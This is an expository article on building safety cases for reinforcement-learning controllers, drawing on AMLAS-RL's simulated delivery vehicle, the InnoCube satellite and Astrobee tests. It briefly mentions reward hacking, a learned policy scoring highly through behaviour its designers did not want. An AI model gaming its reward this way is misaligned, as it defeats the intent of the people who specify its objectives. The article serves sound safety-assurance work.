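# Assurance arguments for reinforcement-learning controllers in physical systems

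## Learned controllers and assurance arguments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. A reinforcement-learning controller uses what it has learned to operate a physical system, such as the wheels of a vehicle or the valves of a chemical plant. An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence that such a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written such arguments for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants, where somebody designed the control rule and can explain it. With a learned controller, people choose what to score and where the program practises, but training produces the rule. The argument therefore depends much more on how the training went and how the resulting controller behaves under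 test.

### The learning loop

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates AMLAS-RL, a method for building such arguments, on a simulated delivery vehicle. The two-wheeled vehicle must reach a goal in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones where staying too long could damage the goods. It has three rings of 16 range sensors, one each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. At each time step, the controller uses the 48 readings to set each wheel's velocity between −1 and 1, and the vehicle's movement then changes the readings. Because the controller and vehicle form a closed loop, in which each affects what the other does next, a poor command at one step alters the conditions of every later step.

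The state is the vehicle's situation at a given moment, and the action is the pair of wheel velocities. The reward function is the formula that scores each step. For this vehicle, it rewards distance gained towards the goal, with penalties of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to finish.

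The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi: S \to \mathrm{Dist}(A)$ maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. The learner can sample $P$ by acting and recording what follows, so it does not need an explicit formula for $P$. This is much of the method's appeal for systems that are hard to model.

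Real sensors often measure only part of the state. The delivery vehicle's energy supply drains at a constant rate, and a mission fails if it runs out before the vehicle arrives. The 48 range readings do not include the energy level, so the policy cannot learn to drive differently when energy is low, however long it trains.

What the policy learns to maximise is the return, the total reward over a run with later rewards discounted:

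$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount matters for safety. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a common value, a collision penalty of 10 that is 60 steps ahead counts for less than half a point in the current decision. Two value functions measure how good a policy $\pi$ is. The state-value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on.

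Both are averages, which can hide rare failures. Suppose one policy earns a return of 5 on every run, while another earns 8 on nine runs out of ten and crashes on the tenth for −10. The second has the higher expected return, 6.2 against 5, so an algorithm that works perfectly will select the policy that crashes one time in ten. A high return is evidence that training achieved its objective, but showing that the vehicle is safe requires separate evidence. Reward hacking, where a policy scores highly through behaviour its designers did not want, is a further reason to require it.

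### Neural networks, simulators and frozen policies

A policy for a toy problem can be a table with one row per state, but 48 continuous sensor readings produce too many states for a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, which can give an output even for states that did not appear in training. Imrie and colleagues use two networks for the vehicle. A critic network learns to estimate the value of an action in a given state, and an actor network learns to output wheel velocities to which the critic assigns high values. Only the actor is needed in service.

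*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned policy for turning InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, to a commanded orientation. InnoCube already had a conventional controller, which multiplies the orientation error by one hand-tuned constant and the rotation rate by another (with a scaling factor for one axis) and combines the two into a torque. An engineer can work out on paper what that rule does for any error. The learned policy is a file of about 105 kilobytes of network weights that takes in the current and previous states along with the last wheel command, and outputs three torques. It runs quickly, taking about 38 milliseconds per pass on the satellite's small processor, but working out on paper what it will do for every input is much harder than for the conventional controller.

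Such a policy needs an enormous amount of practice. The last round of training for InnoCube ran to a billion time steps, which at one control decision per second is about 32 years of satellite time. The policy also needs to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain outcomes in order to learn from them. Developers therefore tend to train in a simulator, where practice is fast and a crash does no damage. However, the simulator's mistakes carry over into any argument built on simulated experience. Training on the hardware gets the physics right, but every exploratory action then happens on the real machine. Developers can combine the two by training in simulation and then fine-tuning on the machine. Imrie and colleagues count both simulator and hardware as the training environment, meaning the set-up that generates the states the policy learns from, and apply the same standards of accuracy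 and coverage to each.

Wherever a policy was trained, its assurance argument also depends on whether it keeps learning in service. If the policy is frozen before deployment, the tests describe the same policy that later drives the vehicle, though its environment may change. This is no longer true if learning continues. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) points out that the program running tomorrow may make different decisions from the one running today, so predictions made at design time can stop holding during operation. An argument for such a system has to cover the learning process as well as the current policy.

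Retraining on the ground raises a milder version of the problem. After the first flight test, the InnoCube team trained its policy further, because the original training had not included the satellite's limit on rotation rate. The retrained policy was also frozen, but test results for the old policy do not automatically apply to it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, and an accident is the harm itself. In Bragg and Habli's example of a gas canister, the high-pressure gas is the hazard and a violent rupture is the accident. A stronger canister or a relief valve lowers the risk. For the delivery vehicle, being on course for the obstacle with no room left to turn is a hazard. A safety requirement states what the system must do to keep the risk acceptable. One of the vehicle's requirements limits the probability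 of a collision to 0.1 per mission.

A safety case is the complete documented form of an assurance argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe it as evidence together with a clear and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. They add that standards and regulations already require safety cases for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. The claim is the statement under dispute, the evidence is the test results, proofs and records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The operating context is part of the claim. A vehicle that is safe in its operating domain (the stated conditions in which it is meant to work) may be dangerous elsewhere, and the safety case does not cover its use there.

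Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard graphical language. A "goal" in this notation is a claim, and a "solution" is a piece of evidence. With results that Imrie and colleagues report for the vehicle, a small branch could read:

- Goal G1: The frozen policy poses an acceptably low risk of collision in the vehicle's operating domain.
- Sub-goal G2: On missions with randomly placed objects, the vehicle hits the obstacle at most one time in ten.
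- Solution Sn1: In 500 random trials run by a separate verification team, 5.4% of missions ended in a collision.

Each line supports the one above it. A full diagram would add a strategy between G1 and G2, explaining why random placement is a fair way to break the claim down. It would also include a description of the operating domain as context and the assumption that the simulator reproduces the vehicle's motion. The exercise is useful because it shows where the reasoning is thin. The step from Sn1 to G2 is fairly short, but the step from G2 to G1 is much longer because it depends on one collision in ten missions being acceptable and on real missions resembling random placements. More trials of the same kind would not establish either.

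In the notation, a small diamond also marks a claim that still needs support. Bragg and Habli use it in their outline argument for reinforcement learning. They divide their top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, into four: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change its behaviour safely as it learns, it can move safely into a fail-safe state if it cannot change its behaviour safely, and the fail-safe state is itself safe. They mark the first of these with the diamond. For a frozen policy, the second claim largely no longer applies, which simplifies the argument considerably.

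The separate verification team in Sn1 guards against two problems. First, developers may train several candidate policies and keep the one that does best on their internal tests. Some of that lead will be luck, so the chosen policy's score tends to overstate its performance. Second, developers who can see the test scenarios can tune a policy to pass them, even without meaning to cheat. In AMLAS-RL, another team writes the verification plan, and the developers have no access to it while they build the system.

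### Three physical deployments

Learned controllers are already used outside the laboratory. In each of three accounts from 2025, the operators relied heavily on something other than the policy for safety.

InnoCube's policy, trained entirely in simulation, first turned the satellite in orbit on 30 October 2025 and settled within one degree of the target on every axis after 114 seconds. The team's failure analysis had identified fast spinning as the main danger, because rotation above 20 degrees per second could strain the antennas and weaken communications and solar power. So the engineers wrapped the policy in what they call a Safety Cage. It capped the speed and torque of the reaction wheels that turn the satellite, and a monitor running independently of the control loop would switch the policy off if a reading crossed a limit. Experiments could last at most 15 minutes, and the monitor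 never had to intervene.

That clean record is encouraging, but it covers only a handful of short experiments, and the simulator was inaccurate in some ways. In one series of flights, the satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to settle on six repeated turns, compared with 36 to 38 seconds in simulation. The real wheels sometimes ignored commands for several seconds, which the simulator did not model. Pointing accuracy carried over to orbit but timing did not, so a safety claim that depended on timing would have failed. Djebko and colleagues call for more research on formal verification (mathematical proof about a system's behaviour) to complement the cage.

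*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on the International Space Station in which the fallback had to act. The test, on 27 May 2025, used Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm across that flies through the cabin on electric fans. The policy had already been tested in several simulators and then on the ground, where an identical robot floated on air over a granite table. It was less accurate than Astrobee's standard controller throughout, but still within the robot's limits for success. During about seven minutes on the station, the first attempt to dock failed. The position error crossed a preset threshold, and the software automatically switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt,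 which succeeded. The team could not establish the cause of the failure but suspects a fault in how the robot estimated its position. The test is stronger evidence for the fallback than one in which it never activated, at least for that one kind of failure. Chapin and colleagues leave verifiable safety guarantees for the policy itself to future research.

The industrial case is larger and much less well documented. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several reinforcement-learning controllers were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It trained the controllers on a simulator of the plant, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the existing control system, CENTUM VP, so that the plant's own safety functions stayed in place. Yokogawa reported early efficiency gains, with 10% to 15% less use of steam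 and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas). The announcement gives no numbers for alarms, process upsets or interventions by the safety functions, and does not specify whether the controllers keep learning in service. The technology is nevertheless moving towards the company's standard product range. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that a new version of CENTUM, on sale from 19 November 2026, would support "AI control", though that label need not mean reinforcement learning.

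Both space systems had a safe fallback if the policy failed. InnoCube can tumble with its wheels idle and still collect enough sunlight to keep its batteries charged, and Astrobee can hover. The delivery vehicle's fallback is less safe. Stopping would keep it from driving into the obstacle, but its energy drains at the same rate whether or not it moves, and if it stops inside an unsafe zone, the goods stay exposed.

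## Why methods for assuring supervised learning fit a learned policy poorly

The delivery vehicle has no fully safe fallback, so its assurance argument has to rely heavily on evidence about the policy. The best-developed methods for producing it come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples paired with correct answers. One is AMLAS, which Imrie and colleagues adapted for reinforcement learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) focuses mainly on supervised learning that finishes before deployment, and says only that reinforcement learning "may also benefit".

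### What supervised assurance rests on

Paterson and colleagues apply AMLAS to a detector that looks for stop signs in a car's video frames. Training starts from a fixed set of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label. It produces a function $h$ that approximates the unknown function $f$ from images to correct labels. The safety requirements are error rates per frame. The detector must find the sign in 95% of frames where one stands within 80 metres on the planned path, and it must have less than a 1% probability in each frame of reporting a sign that is not there.

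To check such requirements, a verification team runs $h$ on labelled images that the developers never used and counts the mistakes. The count estimates

$$\mathrm{err}(h) = P_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq f(x)\,]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of images the car will meet on the road. The estimate is sound if the labels are correct and the test images also come from $D$. The method also depends on $D$ staying the same whichever detector the team picks, so that one set of images can test a hundred candidates. This is a simplification, because a car that brakes for a sign sees different frames afterwards, but for judging single images it is usually close enough.

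For a policy, every part of this changes:

| Basis of the argument | Stop-sign detector | Delivery-vehicle policy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A fixed set of images | States that arise as the policy drives |
| Correct answers | A person can label each image | Several actions may be acceptable, depending on what follows |
| Held-out test | Unseen images of similar roads | Recorded states reflect whichever controller was driving |
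| Measure of error | Mistakes per frame | Collisions and exposure per mission |
| Specification | Labelled examples and an error limit | A reward function, with separate safety requirements |

### States, labels and sequences

A policy's actions help determine which states it visits, so changing the policy $\pi$ also changes $d_\pi$, the average distribution of states over a run. A policy that passes close to the obstacle visits many close-range states, while one that keeps its distance visits hardly any.

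When Imrie and colleagues placed objects at random, the vehicle spent an average of 15.51 time steps per mission in unsafe zones. When they started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, the same policy averaged 23.48, above the limit of 20 in the safety requirements. A failure rate therefore depends on both the policy and the distribution of states, and a new policy may need a new distribution.

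Held-out recordings do not solve this, because a log of an older controller contains only the states that followed that controller's commands. If the new policy turns right where the old one turned left, the log does not contain what would have happened next. The team could still check how often the two controllers agree, but disagreement is not necessarily an error.

Reinforcement learning also lacks labels that identify the correct action in each state. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering left and steering right may both be safe, but a policy that alternates between them can still hit the obstacle. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ depends on the policy because an action's value depends on the actions that follow it. Imrie and colleagues conclude that engineers should analyse sequences of steps, since "safe" is hard to define for a single state and action. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou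 and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, add that a policy may pass through a temporarily bad state on the way to a good one. They propose checking both the action chosen in each state and the resulting sequences.

An error rate per step can also fail to show how much harm the errors do. Suppose the vehicle runs ten missions of 250 steps and spends 100 of those 2,500 steps in unsafe zones, a rate of 4%. If the unsafe steps are spread evenly, 10 to a mission, no mission breaks the 20-step limit, but if they all fall in two missions, 50 in each, both break it.

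In supervised learning, the data set provides much of the specification, because every labelled stop sign is an example of what the detector should do. The vehicle learns from a reward function instead of examples of correct driving, and that function may match the safety requirements poorly. It subtracts 0.1 for every step in an unsafe zone, so the twenty-first step is penalised no more than the first, even though the requirement allows at most 20. A policy could therefore earn the highest possible return and still break the requirement. A badly chosen penalty also affects every step it applies to, while a wrong label affects only one example.

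### How small errors compound

Imitation learning is a useful test case because it does have labels. A policy learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, and the expert's recorded action is the correct answer for each state. If supervised methods worked for any controller, they should work here. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that they can fail badly, because the learned policy influences the states on which it will later be tested. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as

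$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under the learned policy, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, and $T$ is the number of steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert, measured on the states the expert visits.

For illustration, suppose the error rate is 0.001 and a run lasts 250 steps, at which point the vehicle runs out of energy. Suppose also that the expert incurs no cost and each bad step has a cost of 1. If errors are independent and each spoils a single step, the expected cost is $250 \times 0.001 = 0.25$. The compounding bound is $250^2 \times 0.001 = 62.5$, 250 times as much.

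The lower figure assumes that the error rate stays at 0.001 on the states that the learned policy itself reaches, and that each mistake affects no more than one step. The bound makes neither assumption, and allows for the possibility that the policy gets every remaining step wrong once it has left the recorded states. The errors do not have to be independent for the lower figure to hold, because expected values add up whether or not the errors are related.

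A calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a case in between. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and a policy that is lost from then on pays for the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. With the same numbers,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{250} (251-t)\times 0.001 \times 0.999^{\,t-1} \approx 28.9$$

About 22% of runs contain an error, and those runs lose about 131 steps on average. The average loss over all runs reaches 62.5 steps only if the errors come early. A policy that errs 25% of the time on the first step and never afterwards still has an average error rate of 0.001 over 250 steps, but a quarter of its runs could be lost from the start. So a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time in a test could lose an average of 0.25, 28.9 or 62.5 steps per run. The highest figure is a worst-case bound, not a prediction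 for a typical controller, but the agreement score alone is not enough to rule it out.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the learned policy drive, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the policy reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. They also prove a bound on the extra cost that can be smaller, $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the learned policy's own states and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With $u = 1$ the illustration gives 0.25 again, and with $u = 10$ it gives 2.5. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. An assurance argument built this way needs evidence that mistakes are recoverable as well as rare.

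Counting mistakes also works poorly when actions are continuous. A network that outputs wheel velocities will almost never match the expert's numbers exactly, so its error rate would be close to 100% however well it drove. Measuring the size of the error instead does not restore the old guarantee. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some systems a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances fade quickly by themselves.

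The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but destabilise the other, and the recordings do not contain enough information to tell which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of one such system, doing nothing eventually outperformed every learned policy they tried. They chose deliberately hard cases, and also found ways to avoid the problem, including committing to short sequences of actions and collecting demonstrations from a wider range of states.

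The result covers offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed recording and takes no actions during training. It does not directly cover the delivery vehicle's policy, which trained on states that its own actions produced, an advantage over imitation. The same mechanism can still occur in service if a small difference between the simulator and the real vehicle leads the policy into states it never encountered in training.

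### One policy or the algorithm that produced it

Training also depends on chance. A random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, typically affects the network's initial weights and the actions tried during exploration. Two runs with identical code and settings but different seeds usually produce different policies. Supervised learning has this problem too, and Paterson and colleagues note that each trained detector is distinct, but the differences tend to be larger in reinforcement learning.

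In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured how much performance varied across 100 training runs per task on simulated control problems. They expressed the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the scoring range. Across 21 tasks on which every algorithm made at least some progress, the gap near the end of training averaged 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC, two widely used algorithms, and 11% for TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model. In their supervised experiments, the gap never exceeded 5%. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO runs failed, and the usual summary of mean plus or minus one standard deviation did not include the failed runs.

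Results from safety-focused algorithms also vary between training runs. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms, seven of them designed to limit safety costs, with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the average score extended about 90% either side of the mean with two seeds and 22% with five, then narrowed only slowly as seeds were added. The hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% at 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy. On two tasks, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

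Other results show smaller differences between seeds. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports small seed variance for offline reinforcement learning on goal-reaching tasks, equivalent to a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points in success rate. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares four kinds of imitation-trained policy on a real robot arm. For one kind, seeds differed in whether the arm started moving at all, while another kind showed no detectable difference between trained models. Repeat tests of the same policy also gave different scores, so a gap between two seeds after a few trials may be partly test noise.

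A few percentage points can matter when a policy passes narrowly. The delivery vehicle must complete at least 60% of its missions, and it completed 60.8% in 500 random verification trials. Imrie and colleagues report one trained policy, so readers can't tell from their results how often the same training plan would produce another that passes.

Whether differences between policies trained from different seeds weaken the safety case depends on what it claims. If the claim is that one frozen policy is safe enough, the team can test that exact file of weights, and a bad policy from another seed is not direct evidence against it. To claim that the training procedure produces safe policies, the team needs results from many seeds, including the failures. A system that keeps learning needs something closer to the second claim, and so does an operator who plans to retrain regularly without repeating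 all the tests. For their two most critical classes of aviation system, Ribeiro and colleagues require a retrained policy to be certified again, because retraining can change behaviour that was correct in the earlier version.

Published averages for an algorithm are therefore weak evidence about the policy in a particular vehicle. Fixing the seed can help investigators reproduce that policy, but it doesn't make the averages better evidence. *GzDRL* (2026) reports that five runs with the same seed produced identical weights in a simulated drone-hovering task, while final returns varied by about 7% across different seeds. Runs don't always repeat exactly. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), paired reruns of one simulated task differed by up to 47% in return, and in four of the five pairs the safety cost differed more than twofold at some point in training.

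Evidence about a training procedure is especially hard to collect on real machines. *SEVI* (2026) describes a robot that learned to insert a USB connector, with three separate three-hour training sessions for each method. The results were consistent across sessions, but if 30% of training runs failed, as in the pendulum task, all three runs would still succeed about 34% of the time.

### What carries over

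Much of the assurance process for supervised learning still applies to a learned policy. Scoping, which describes the system, its operating domain and the safety requirements on the learned component, hardly depends on how that component learned. A damaged delivery vehicle puts the operators who retrieve it at risk whether a neural network or a hand-written rule controlled it. Imrie and colleagues keep the scoping stage of AMLAS unchanged and also keep the separate verification team.

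Integration testing, which checks the component inside the complete system, arguably suits a policy even better than a detector, because it examines the closed loop. The main change is to the log of erroneous behaviour, which Imrie and colleagues want to cover sequences of states, since the decision that caused a collision may have come many steps earlier. Data management changes the most, with plans for training and testing replacing the fixed data sets.

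A simulator also makes fresh test data easy to generate, which is usually hard in supervised testing. In Paterson and colleagues' example, too few images show heavy rain, so the team has to add synthetic ones. The vehicle's verification team, by contrast, can generate a new mission whenever it wants. The states in that mission come from the policy's own driving, and nobody has to label the actions, because the simulator records whether the vehicle crashed.

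Tomilin and colleagues measured Safety-Gymnasium, the simulator that Imrie and colleagues used, at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second on their tasks. At that rate, 500 missions of up to 250 steps would take between 6 and 42 seconds. CRAX reached about a million steps per second on two tasks, enough for a million such missions in just over four minutes. That makes it practical to look for failures far too rare to appear in 500 trials, and to repeat the whole test for every retrained policy. But extra runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance, and more simulated turns would not have revealed the unresponsive reaction wheels that InnoCube's team found in orbit.

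## The AMLAS-RL procedure, stage by stage

AMLAS-RL keeps the six stages of AMLAS in the same order, but Imrie and colleagues replace the collection of data sets with plans for generating experience, which the team must write and justify. At the end of each stage, engineers write an argument by filling in a template (an argument pattern) with the evidence they have just collected. The last column below gives each pattern's main claim, as Hawkins and colleagues set it out for AMLAS.

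| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its operating environment and the learned component | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component meets its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Allocated requirements | Requirements that engineers can train and test against | The trained model satisfies the allocated requirements |
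| 3. Data management | Requirements from stage 2 | Data requirements and a report justifying them; training, internal test and verification plans | The data for building and checking the model are sufficient |
| 4. Model learning | Requirements from stage 2; training and internal test plans | Policy, development log, internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Model verification | Requirements from stage 2; verification plan; policy | Verification results and log | The model meets each safety requirement |
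| 6. Model deployment | System safety requirements; system and environment descriptions; policy; operational scenarios | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour | The component still meets its requirements inside the whole system |

The scoping claim at the top splits into a development branch and a deployment branch. In the development branch, the requirements claim rests on one verification claim per requirement, each supported by test results or proofs. The arguments from stages 3 and 4 attach to the side of this branch and give reasons to trust its contents. For the delivery vehicle, the 5.4% collision rate would support a verification claim directly, while the stage 3 argument would contain the reasons for treating those 500 missions as a fair sample.

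Imrie and colleagues do not include versions of the argument patterns adapted to reinforcement learning, or a finished argument for the vehicle. This omission matters most at stage 3, where the original claim is about data sets that the adapted procedure no longer uses.

### Scoping and requirements

Stage 1 is the same as in AMLAS, and its requirements must not depend on the technology. For the delivery vehicle, the team used domain knowledge to set a minimum success rate of 60% and a starting energy of 250 units. The vehicle uses one unit per time step, so it has 250 steps to reach the goal.

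The team also carried out a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a structured review of how a system could depart from its intended behaviour. It found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, could put the goods at substantial risk. The three safety requirements are:

- SR1: The vehicle reaches the destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: The vehicle spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
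- SR3: The probability that the vehicle hits the obstacle on a mission is at most 0.1.

The published wording of SR3 is ambiguous. A reader could take 0.1 as the probability of avoiding a collision, but the verification team's formal version treats it as an upper limit on collisions.

The HAZOP gives a reason for the 20-step limit, but Imrie and colleagues give no comparable reason for accepting one collision in ten missions. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving such limits from an existing system's performance, standards, or the views of experts and users. In both methods, the argument for the learned component assumes that the allocated requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify them. If one collision in ten missions is too many, the vehicle could still be too dangerous to use even if every later stage succeeds.

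Stage 2 turns the allocated requirements into a form that engineers can build to, and the two methods start to differ here. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a car that must identify pedestrians near a crossing. Engineers cannot build an image-recognition model to that requirement directly, so they restate it as a limit on the boxes the model draws around people. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

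A policy's requirements need less translation because the policy acts on the world directly. Imrie and colleagues expect them to overlap with those of the whole system, and the overlap grows with the amount of control the policy has. A policy that only steers a car shares responsibility with whatever controls the speed. The delivery vehicle's policy controls all of its movement, so the three requirements pass through stage 2 unchanged.

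The team marks SR2 and SR3 as conflicting with the main objective, since the quickest route may run through an unsafe zone or close to the obstacle. SR1 does not conflict with it. The engineers therefore know about the trade-off before they choose an algorithm. They could subtract a penalty from the reward, as they did here, or use a constrained Markov decision process, which maximises expected return while keeping expected cost under a limit.

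Hawkins and colleagues say that the requirements must always cover robustness as well as performance. By robustness they mean performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from those in training, for example because a sensor has failed. None of the vehicle's three requirements covers robustness. A policy could satisfy all three in simulation and still drive badly if one of the vehicle's 48 range sensors failed.

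### Plans in place of data sets

The largest change comes at stage 3. In AMLAS, the team collects three data sets: development data for building the model, internal test data for the developers' own checks, and verification data for a separate team. AMLAS-RL replaces them with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan.

Both methods judge the data by the same four properties, which Imrie and colleagues reinterpret for a simulator. Relevance means the simulated sensor inputs match those the policy will receive in service. Accuracy means the simulator reproduces the real dynamics, and completeness means it covers the operating environment. Balance is addressed in the training plan, which should encourage exploration and revisiting states where useful.

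These properties are harder to check for a plan than for a data set. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier that has to handle 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight levels of occlusion. That makes 16,856 combinations, and the team can list the ones that have no images. A training plan can specify where the objects start, but most of the states that follow depend on how the policy drives, so the team cannot count them in advance.

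Developers design the reward function at stage 4, but it influences which states the policy explores, and therefore the properties that the team was supposed to settle at stage 3. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and leave it to future work. Until this is resolved, it would be sensible to check the four properties again after training, using the states that the policy actually visited.

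The vehicle's training plan uses the Safety-Gymnasium simulator and places every object uniformly at random in an unoccupied position. An episode (one practice run) ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or has driven for 500 time steps. The team set this limit at twice what the energy supply allows so that the policy has more time to explore.

The plan starts with 500 episodes, a number based on the team's experience, which limits the first round of training to 250,000 time steps. The last round for the InnoCube satellite was 4,000 times as long. For each episode, the developers record the total reward, whether and how quickly the vehicle reached the goal, any collision, and the time in unsafe zones. They use these records to decide whether to test the policy, train it for longer or rebuild it. They use the reward for little more than checking whether the policy is learning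 and has stabilized.

Imrie and colleagues write that Safety-Gymnasium can capture the vehicle's dynamics perfectly. That is reasonable because the vehicle exists only in the simulator, but the example therefore omits much of the work on relevance and accuracy that a real vehicle would need.

The internal test plan consists of 1,000 missions with randomly placed objects, this time with the energy limit enforced. The verification plan has three parts:

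- 500 missions with randomly placed objects.
- 250 missions that start between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. A collision counts as coming within 0.1 metres, so the vehicle has 0.1 to 0.2 metres to spare.
- 5,000 missions that supply the probabilities for a simplified Markov model of the vehicle, which the team then checks with the software tool PRISM.

The rule that developers must not see this plan comes from AMLAS, where Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to test models "to breaking point". In AMLAS-RL, the hidden material is a set of scenarios instead of images. For the delivery vehicle, the first part of the plan contains little that the developers don't already know, because it places objects the same way their own tests do. The close starts are most likely to reveal something the developers missed.

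### Training and test results

At stage 4, the developers design the reward function, choose a learning algorithm and train the policy. They chose deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which uses the actor and critic networks described earlier, on the grounds that it suits continuous states and actions. The development log records these decisions, along with the reward function and any separate cost function. If a later stage fails, the log can help them work out which decision to change.

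The developers may train several candidate policies, even with different reward functions, and use the internal test plan to choose between them. Returns would be a poor way to compare policies trained with different reward functions, because each function scores the same drive differently. Imrie and colleagues report one policy, which met all three limits in the internal tests and went to the verification team.

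The table shows the results from both teams. Every mission ends at the goal, in a collision or with the energy used up, so the last row is 100% minus the shares for the first two outcomes.

| Measure | Limit | Internal tests (1,000 missions) | General verification (500) | Starts near the obstacle (250) | Model checking (based on 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% (fails) | 60.4% |
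| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 (fails) | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Ran out of energy (calculated) | None set separately | 32.2% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 33.8% |

The policy narrowly passed SR1 in the internal tests, with two successful missions to spare out of 1,000, and in general verification, with four to spare out of 500. Among the missions that started near the obstacle, it fell six short of the 150 successes it needed. Margins this small could easily be due to chance, and a confidence interval would show how uncertain they are.

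Running out of energy is the most common failure, about six times as common as a collision in general verification. In the internal tests, successful missions ended with an average of 161 units of energy left, so they took about 89 steps. Nearly a third of missions used all 250 steps without arriving. This suggests that in many failures the vehicle was stuck or circling rather than running out just short of the goal, though the published averages cannot confirm it. If so, identifying the layouts where this happens would help more than a bigger battery.

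The test figures for unsafe zones do not establish that the policy meets SR2, because SR2 limits the time in those zones on each mission and the tests report an average over missions. An average of 15.51 steps shows that the policy does not constantly break the limit, but a large minority of missions could still have gone well over 20 steps.

The internal collision rate of 7.56% is also impossible over 1,000 missions, because it would mean 75.6 collisions, though the verification rates do correspond to whole numbers of missions. The discrepancy in the collision rate is too small to affect whether the policy passes, but an assessor would want to check the figure against the raw test log before accepting it as evidence.

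### Returning to an earlier stage

When the vehicle started close to an obstacle, it violated SR1 and SR2 but still met SR3. This is slightly surprising, since starting there should make collisions more likely. The collision rate did rise, from 5.4% to 7.6%, but stayed under the limit. Time in unsafe zones rose by half. Imrie and colleagues do not explain these results.

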